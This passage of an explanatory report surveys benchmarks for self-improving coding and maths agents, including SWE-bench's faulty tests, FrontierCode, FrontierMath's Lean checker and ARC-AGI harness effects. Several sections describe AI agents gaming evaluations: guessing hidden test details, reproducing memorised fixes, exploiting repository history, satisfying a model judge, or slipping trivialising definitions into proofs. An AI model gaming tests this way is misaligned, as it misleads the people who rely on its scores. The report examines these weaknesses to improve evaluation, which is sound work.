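|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that improved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had improved on Polyglot. Little of the Polyglot agent's improvement carried over to SWE-bench. One possible reason is that SWE-bench tasks may require edits to several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing a solution in a single file. If so, how general the agent's new skills were depended on the choice of benchmark.

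### An open-ended search with a fixed score

Zhang and colleagues call the search open-ended because the archive keeps agents that have not yet led to improvements. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both ancestors. The archive is therefore a partial answer to Lehman and Stanley's argument about deception.

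The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its agents but not the benchmark used to score them, whereas POET changes both its agents and the obstacle courses they cross. Once the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had mastered the benchmark, it would no longer guide the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the tasks along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes". The agents also cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

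A further assumption is that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption often fails. An agent's benchmark score correlated only weakly with how good its descendants became. They proposed judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade score pools the results of the whole family:

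clade score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants ÷ tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants

Suppose agent A is the better coder, but each agent has had two children:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own result | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| First child | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Second child | 21 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Clade score | 75 of 180 (42%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

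If the search used A's and B's own scores, it would tend to edit A again. The clade score favours B, whose code has turned out to be easier to build on.

To choose which agent to edit, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random success rate for each agent, consistent with its clade's results so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more when a clade has few results, so an agent from that clade can be picked even if its clade score isn't the highest. The system tests agents one task at a time and decides after each test whether to continue testing or create a new agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep testing an agent even after it failed nine tasks in a row.

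At the end, the system compares the agents at a chosen percentile of their plausible success rates and picks the highest. At the 5th percentile, for example, an agent that passed all five of its tasks would score about 61%, and one that passed 45 out of 60 would score about 65%, so the second agent would win. This guards against choosing an agent that was merely lucky.

On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 56.67%, compared with 50% and 53.33% for two earlier methods, one of which was the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also used 2.38 times less computing time. The percentages suggest that the scores come from 60 tasks. If so, the method solved only two more tasks than the better of the earlier methods. A separate test on SWE-bench Lite is more impressive, because the agent matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents even though both the tasks and the model had changed.

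Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how good each agent's descendants will become is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The pooled score only estimates this. A new agent has no descendants, so the system first judges it by its own results. Pooling gives the search more data, which helps when scores are close together, but all the data still come from one benchmark, and if every agent scores 95% on it, every clade does too.

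### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at editing its own code because its benchmark tested coding, and editing its own code is a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. The routine that proposed new features was also fixed, and people had designed it specifically for coding.

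A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The system keeps an archive as before, but it can now also change its improvement procedure. Zhang and colleagues tried it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on held-out tasks.

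| | Starting agent | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Version customised by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper decisions | 0 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. The difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant, so Hyperagents, which nobody had to adapt, did about as well as a system that people had adapted to each field.

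The meta agents invented tools for their own work, such as a record of scores across generations and a written memory. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and suggested combining it with the better-balanced generation 64.

Zhang and colleagues then tested these meta agents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to build a better grader. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run, while the transferred ones raised accuracy from 0 to 0.630. The starting score of 0 was again due to a formatting failure. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the gain came almost entirely from transferred skill at making improvements.

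This comes close to testing whether a loop can keep improving when its target changes. In a longer run of 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change again, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience with earlier benchmarks sped up progress on the next one, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to a higher final score.

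Zhang and colleagues caution that their results come from "finite benchmark settings with fixed task distributions" and "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The scoring rules, which people set, and the underlying language models also stayed the same throughout. Hiding the test tasks kept the agents from seeing the answers but did not rule out gaming of the training score.

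### How Verified and Pro wore out

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task is based on a problem that somebody reported and somebody else fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the old code, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see. Some of those tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, while others check that nothing else broke. Producing tasks this way takes little work, because the project's developers have already written the tests.

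But each task's tests were written to check one particular fix, and a different fix might fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues chose this set for the Darwin Gödel Machine because they understood all its tasks to be solvable.

Many were not, at least not fairly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

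- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appeared in the task description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description never mentioned. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These were the hardest tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If an agent could pass them only by luck or by knowing the answers, the highest score it could earn fairly would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

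Models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models about each task, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required and that the model remembered from a later version of the software.

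In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some had the same faults as tasks in Verified. Others had misleading descriptions, or tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

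These faults had inflated scores as well as lowering them. The leading model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only about 512 tasks were sound. It must therefore have passed at least about 75 broken ones, around one in eight of its successes.

An agent could also exploit a project's history and access to GitHub. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes changes to the test setup that hide the history and block the access.

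### What a loop learns from a broken target

A task that no version of an agent can pass does little harm to a self-improvement loop, because it doesn't affect which version is selected. Tasks that an agent can pass without the skill they are supposed to measure are more dangerous.

An audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark, found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If this means that the tests accept 8% of wrong solutions and reject 25% of correct ones, an agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly would score about 48, because 45 of its correct solutions and about 3 of its 40 wrong ones would pass.

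Now suppose an edit makes the agent a worse programmer but better at guessing what hidden tests expect, such as the names of functions. It solves only 50 tasks correctly, but the tests reject just 10% of those solutions. It passes 45 of them plus 4 of the 50 it got wrong, so it scores 49, and the loop would keep it despite its weaker programming. Its descendants would inherit the guessing, and because the loop finds edits by studying failed attempts, it might well propose more edits that improve guessing.

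Running more tests would not help, since the error is the same every time, but a held-out test with different faults would. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot matter because names guessed to pass SWE-bench tests would have been little use there. Its SWE-bench score also never rose above 50%, so it had plenty of sound tasks left to learn from. The faults that OpenAI found are a much bigger problem for a loop that starts at 75%, because they cause a large share of the remaining failures.

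### DeepSWE and FrontierCode

Harder targets arrived in time. Pro was available when OpenAI gave up on Verified, and new benchmarks were available when it gave up on Pro. But it took longer to establish how good the replacements were. A loop that followed OpenAI's advice would have spent five months on a benchmark in which about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the faults of tasks taken from old fixes. DeepSWE, from Datacurve, has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, so no published solution exists for a model to have memorized. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the software does instead of looking for a particular solution. Its reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. According to *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, Datacurve wanted to separate leading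 models whose scores on existing benchmarks were too close to tell apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the benchmark as unsaturated. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving agent with a reviewer that improves alongside it, has already used it.

FrontierCode is stricter because it tests whether the people who run a software project would accept the agent's code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 of these maintainers wrote 150 tasks for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and spent over 40 hours on each task. That is at least 6,000 hours of expert work for a set less than a third the size of SWE-bench Verified.

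A solution must work and change only the relevant files. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. A language model also judges the style against the maintainer's instructions. A solution that fails any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero.

One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, so the solution failed. On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

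DeepSWE and FrontierCode can rank the same models differently, because DeepSWE would accept a working solution that no maintainer would want. Even within FrontierCode, the ranking depends on what the user values. GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, and Lu and colleagues considered it the better value. A self-improvement loop that selects agents by one of these standards would keep some that another would reject. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.0* also warns that scores depend on the harness, citing a Grok 4.5 result from a different setup than the public leaderboard's. This dependence matters especially for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it improves only the harness.

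FrontierCode uses a language model as a judge, which creates a new risk that a loop could learn to satisfy the judge without writing better code. Lu and colleagues had the task authors and Devin try to cheat the scoring rules before release. They report 81% fewer scoring errors than on SWE-bench Pro, though this is Cognition's own measurement. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise, but scoring each version in a loop then requires the company's cooperation.

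These benchmarks keep changing too. In version 1.1 of FrontierCode, any run in which the agent had looked up a solution online scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

Another successor shows how much running time such targets could require from a loop. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, including a new version of the programming tool git, each attempted five times with a limit of 20 hours per attempt. Scoring one agent could take 3,400 hours, and scoring 80 versions could take 272,000. If a loop first tried each version once on ten tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, that stage would take up to 16,000 hours and could detect only large improvements.

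## FrontierMath: from problems experts can solve to problems nobody has solved

SWE-bench's hidden tests rejected some correct programs and accepted some wrong ones. Mathematics should be easier to grade reliably, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote the test. Epoch AI, the organisation behind MirrorCode, has supplied the FrontierMath problems since late 2024. It has made them harder by moving from problems that experts had solved to problems that nobody had solved.

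| Problem set | Released | Size at release | How a program grades an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | from late 2024 | 300 | Compares it with the author's answer |
| Tier 4 | July 2025 | 50 | Compares it with the author's answer |
| Open Problems | July 2026 | 50 | Runs a checking program written for that problem |
| Erdős | September 2026 | 68 | Checks a formal proof |

### Problems with known answers

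Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems in FrontierMath's four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason and run code before it submits its answer, often a whole number or a formula. When the first problems came out, Epoch AI reported that models solved fewer than 2% of them.

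OpenAI funded the tiers and got access to most of the problems. In Tier 4 it could see 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. This split allows a rough test of whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

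GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. A score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set.

In the meantime, in June 2026, Epoch had corrected 135 problems across all the tiers and removed 12 more, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. Part of the rise from 38% may therefore come from better answer keys. Experts had vetted every problem, so the errors also suggest that people were struggling to write reliable questions at this level even before models could answer nearly all of them.

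### Checking an answer nobody knows

An answer key requires someone to know the answer. Open Problems avoids this by asking for mathematical objects, such as a curve with an unusual property, that mathematicians have tried and failed to find. A program can check whether a proposed object works.

One problem that Epoch AI lists is to find a genus 2 curve with a rational torsion point of prime order at least 31. A genus 2 curve is the set of solutions to an equation y² = f(x), where f is a polynomial of degree 5 or 6 with no repeated roots. Each such curve has an associated group, a collection of elements that you can add together. A torsion point is an element that gives zero when you add enough copies of it together, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward three hours four times brings it back to the start. The smallest number of copies that gives zero is the element's order, which is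 four in the clock example. The curve and the torsion point must both be described with ordinary fractions.

Suppose a model submits a polynomial f and an element D, and claims that D has order 31. A program could check the claim like this:

1. Confirm that f has the right degree, fractions as coefficients and no repeated roots.
2. Confirm that D belongs to the curve's group and is not zero.
3. Double D five times, giving 2D, 4D, 8D, 16D and 32D, then subtract D to get 31D.
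4. Accept the answer if 31D is zero.

Because 31 is prime, no smaller number of copies could have given zero. The check takes six operations in the group. No comparable shortcut exists for finding the curve. If f has degree 6 and its seven coefficients are whole numbers from −100 to 100, there are about 13 quadrillion combinations, and perhaps none of them works. The author of the checking program doesn't need to know how to find such a curve, so the problem can be one that no human is able to solve.

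Each problem still takes a lot of human work. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) decides whether they are interesting enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. A call for problems on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown asks contributors for a write-up, an exact problem statement and the checking program with test cases. Epoch pays them mostly according to how complicated the program is, and these payments are its main cost. It recovers some of the money by selling access to the checking programs. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer.

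The checks have weaknesses. Epoch tests each program on variants of the problem with known solutions, but it removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct answers. A program can also confirm that a curve works but not that no such curve exists, and Epoch roughly guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution. Some programs accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, an AI system that quickly factored certain very large numbers would almost certainly be using a new idea, but its success would not prove a general theorem.

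### The Erdős problems

Most open problems have no such object to check, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. One example, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the ratio N/2ⁿ stays above some fixed positive number for all such sets. The ratio is 8/16 = 0.5 for the set {1, 2, 4, 8} and 7/16 ≈ 0.44 for {3, 5, 6, 7}.

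A program can check any one set by listing its sums. But a set with a record low ratio would show only that the fixed number, if it exists, must be lower. Mathematicians had got the ratio down to about 0.22. Showing that the answer is no requires a proof that the ratio can get as close to zero as you like, and no finite list of sets can prove that.

*FrontierMath Erdős* therefore asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026. He picked those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and may either prove or disprove it.

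Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a checking program called Comparator, which the organisation that develops Lean built to withstand cheating. It works in four steps:

1. It compiles the submission in isolation, so that code hidden in the proof can't alter the verdict.
2. It requires the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, to match the trusted version exactly. A model can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.
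3. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, including the placeholder that Lean users write for a missing step.
4. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks the logic.

Comparator can't check whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had already written 50 of the 68 statements. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

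Epoch tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture during the official run, but that solution didn't count because it cost too much ($405). Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
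|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the 1931 conjecture) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Much of the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 that Epoch made at 56 other conjectures.

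The set is a reliable target for a self-improvement loop but gives it very little guidance. A version of Astra that was slightly better at mathematics would probably still solve two or three problems. Scoring 80 versions, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine created, would cost about $1.6 million. The loop could instead compare the cost of each solution, but the same model's costs on problem 74 varied almost sixfold.

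Requiring proofs in Lean also hides some of what models can do. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Unsolved problems run out too. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, a quarter of the set in about two months. A solved problem is still a fair test for a model that finished training before the solution appeared, but later models may have seen the answer, so Epoch plans to drop such problems when it compares those models. Open Problems retires each problem as soon as AI solves it.

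### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the two counts are comparable, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems the model was given.

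Company announcements don't always include the number of attempts. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the computing needed to find ten solutions at about $2,000. Epoch spent $220,000 on five, but that figure includes the failures, while OpenAI's covers only solved problems.

A computer can check the main result in only some of the October manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising an article in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had proved the main result in Lean for 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The other 419 need human readers to check them.

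Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

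Reading the rest would take a long time. In First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems, two or three expert referees read each submission. At that rate, the 419 manuscripts would need 838 to 1,257 referee reports. Some are also badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

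A Lean proof removes most of this work but still leaves some for people. In September the same model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution took the model about 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that their arguments did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Someone who read the paper to understand the verified proof would therefore have studied the wrong argument.

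Hansen's study is one of the few independent checks to appear since September, and it covers a single result. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release has not endorsed the findings. Later that month, OpenAI claimed progress on another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI kept it private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

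A self-improvement loop could reward a model for a Lean proof as soon as the checking program accepts it. For a proof in ordinary language, the loop would have to wait for referees or rely on another model's judgement. It would therefore favour mathematics that is easy to write in Lean, even when the more important work is elsewhere.

### Who chooses the problems

Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck for Open Problems, where a program has to be able to check the answer, was coming up with problems. Benchmarks that use Lean have a looser condition, that someone can state the problem in Lean, so they have plenty of unsolved problems to draw on. Another benchmark, OEIS Open, has 492 conjectures that AI translated into Lean from an encyclopedia of number sequences, though Adamczewski and Bloom consider their mathematical significance uncertain. Bloom's 68 problems are a more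 valuable target because he knew which problems other mathematicians cared about.

Even a perfect supply of problems would train only part of what mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) is often much harder than proving it. A loop that scores proofs of given statements does not reward finding good new questions.

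Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions in the October release. They found those questions so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release includes some of the problem-finding that advocates of open-endedness want from an AI system, and mathematicians now have to work out which of those questions were worth asking.

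## ARC-AGI and whether successive benchmarks build general ability

A model that solves every FrontierMath problem may be no better at anything outside mathematics. If each benchmark adds only the skill it tests, a self-improvement loop needs a benchmark for every skill anyone wants. But if mastering one benchmark also makes the next skill easier to learn, far fewer benchmarks might be enough.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns when its existing knowledge helps as little as possible. The series is now in its third version. Models have mastered the first two, and people disagree about whether they became better learners or just better at ARC-AGI.

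### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet, who co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize to run the tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unknown tasks. Suppose two programs both win 90% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. If a programmer wrote the winning strategy into a program, its wins would not count as evidence of intelligence, because it learned nothing.

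A puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple made-up puzzle, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
0 3 0   0 0 0    2 0 2   0 0 0    5 0 0   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 0 0    0 0 2 → 0 0 2    0 0 5 → ? ? ?
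3 0 0   3 3 0    0 2 0   2 2 2    5 0 0   ? ? ?
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 5 0 0 and 5 0 5. Real puzzles have harder rules and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, not language or facts about the world.

### Three versions

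*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI series, describes each new version as a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one revealed. The series is therefore a deliberate succession of benchmarks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from examples | Infer several rules that work together | Learn a game without instructions |
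| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| What counts | Correct grids | Correct grids | Few actions compared with people |

Version 3 is the largest change. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the aim is. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

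*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a score that comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers does. If a good human player needed h actions to finish a level and the agent needed a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for beating the human. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and an agent finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 20 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels.

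The score counts only actions that change the game, not how long an agent thinks between moves or how much training it had. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't show that a typical person could finish them all.

ARC Prize needed an in-house game studio to build version 3. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, who were paid $115 to $140 a session, and kept 135 of the games. If each person attended only one session, these fees alone came to between $56,000 and $68,000. The developers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program one. Their practical test of novelty was whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

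### From 3% to 92.5%, and from 0.5% to 62.7%

| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Version 1 lasted about five years before reasoning models began to master it, and version 2 lasted 16 months. In July, when the best score on version 3 was still 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that version 3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. The launch score of 0.50% comes from an April revision of the paper. ARC Prize first reported a top score of 0.37%, using a somewhat different human baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M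 to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The first two replacement versions of ARC-AGI arrived in time. Version 3 came out four months before version 2 reached 92.5%, so a self-improvement loop could have switched to it without a gap. The benchmark's builders had much less time to prepare a successor to version 3.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet told Fast Company any rapid improvement on version 3 would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When that improvement came, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called it meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

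### What the 99.9% measures

On the day ARC Prize published Astra's 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9%. The model and the set of private games were the same, but the harness was different:

- The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's internal reasoning state between moves and condenses a long history instead of dropping it.

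| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. One explanation is that Astra can work out a game's rules quite easily, but in the standard harness it has only its notes to go on and has to keep working them out again. More reasoning would then make up for poor memory.

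The adapter contains no advice about the games, so the ability to learn them must come from the model. But the model can't use all of that ability without somewhere to keep what it has learned. People who took the test could remember their earlier moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the human test conditions. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other models because it treats them alike. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

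Sol had gained from the same kind of change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official harness. With retained reasoning and a condensed history, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3%, almost five times the official 7.8%. The company claimed only a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

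A harness can also raise a model's score without showing much about the model's own ability. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses designed around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University with a handcrafted strategy raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, which the strategy didn't fit, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

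The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This is also a sensible rule for a loop that rewrites its own harness, because better memory could help with the next benchmark, whereas a routine for one kind of puzzle probably won't.

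### Practising for a test of learning

A benchmark is a poor test of learning if a system has already practised on enough similar puzzles, because it then has little left to learn during the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, deliberately or by accident. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the official test would be new to the model. This is also how a self-improvement loop is supposed to use a benchmark.

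ARC Prize's evidence is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This shows that the model's training data included material about the benchmark, but that material could have come from years of public discussion, so the line doesn't establish that anyone trained the model on millions of puzzles.

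Small specialised models are better evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability.

| Model | Size | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's puzzle model | 75 million parameters | about 76% | about 17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | about 45% | about 8% |

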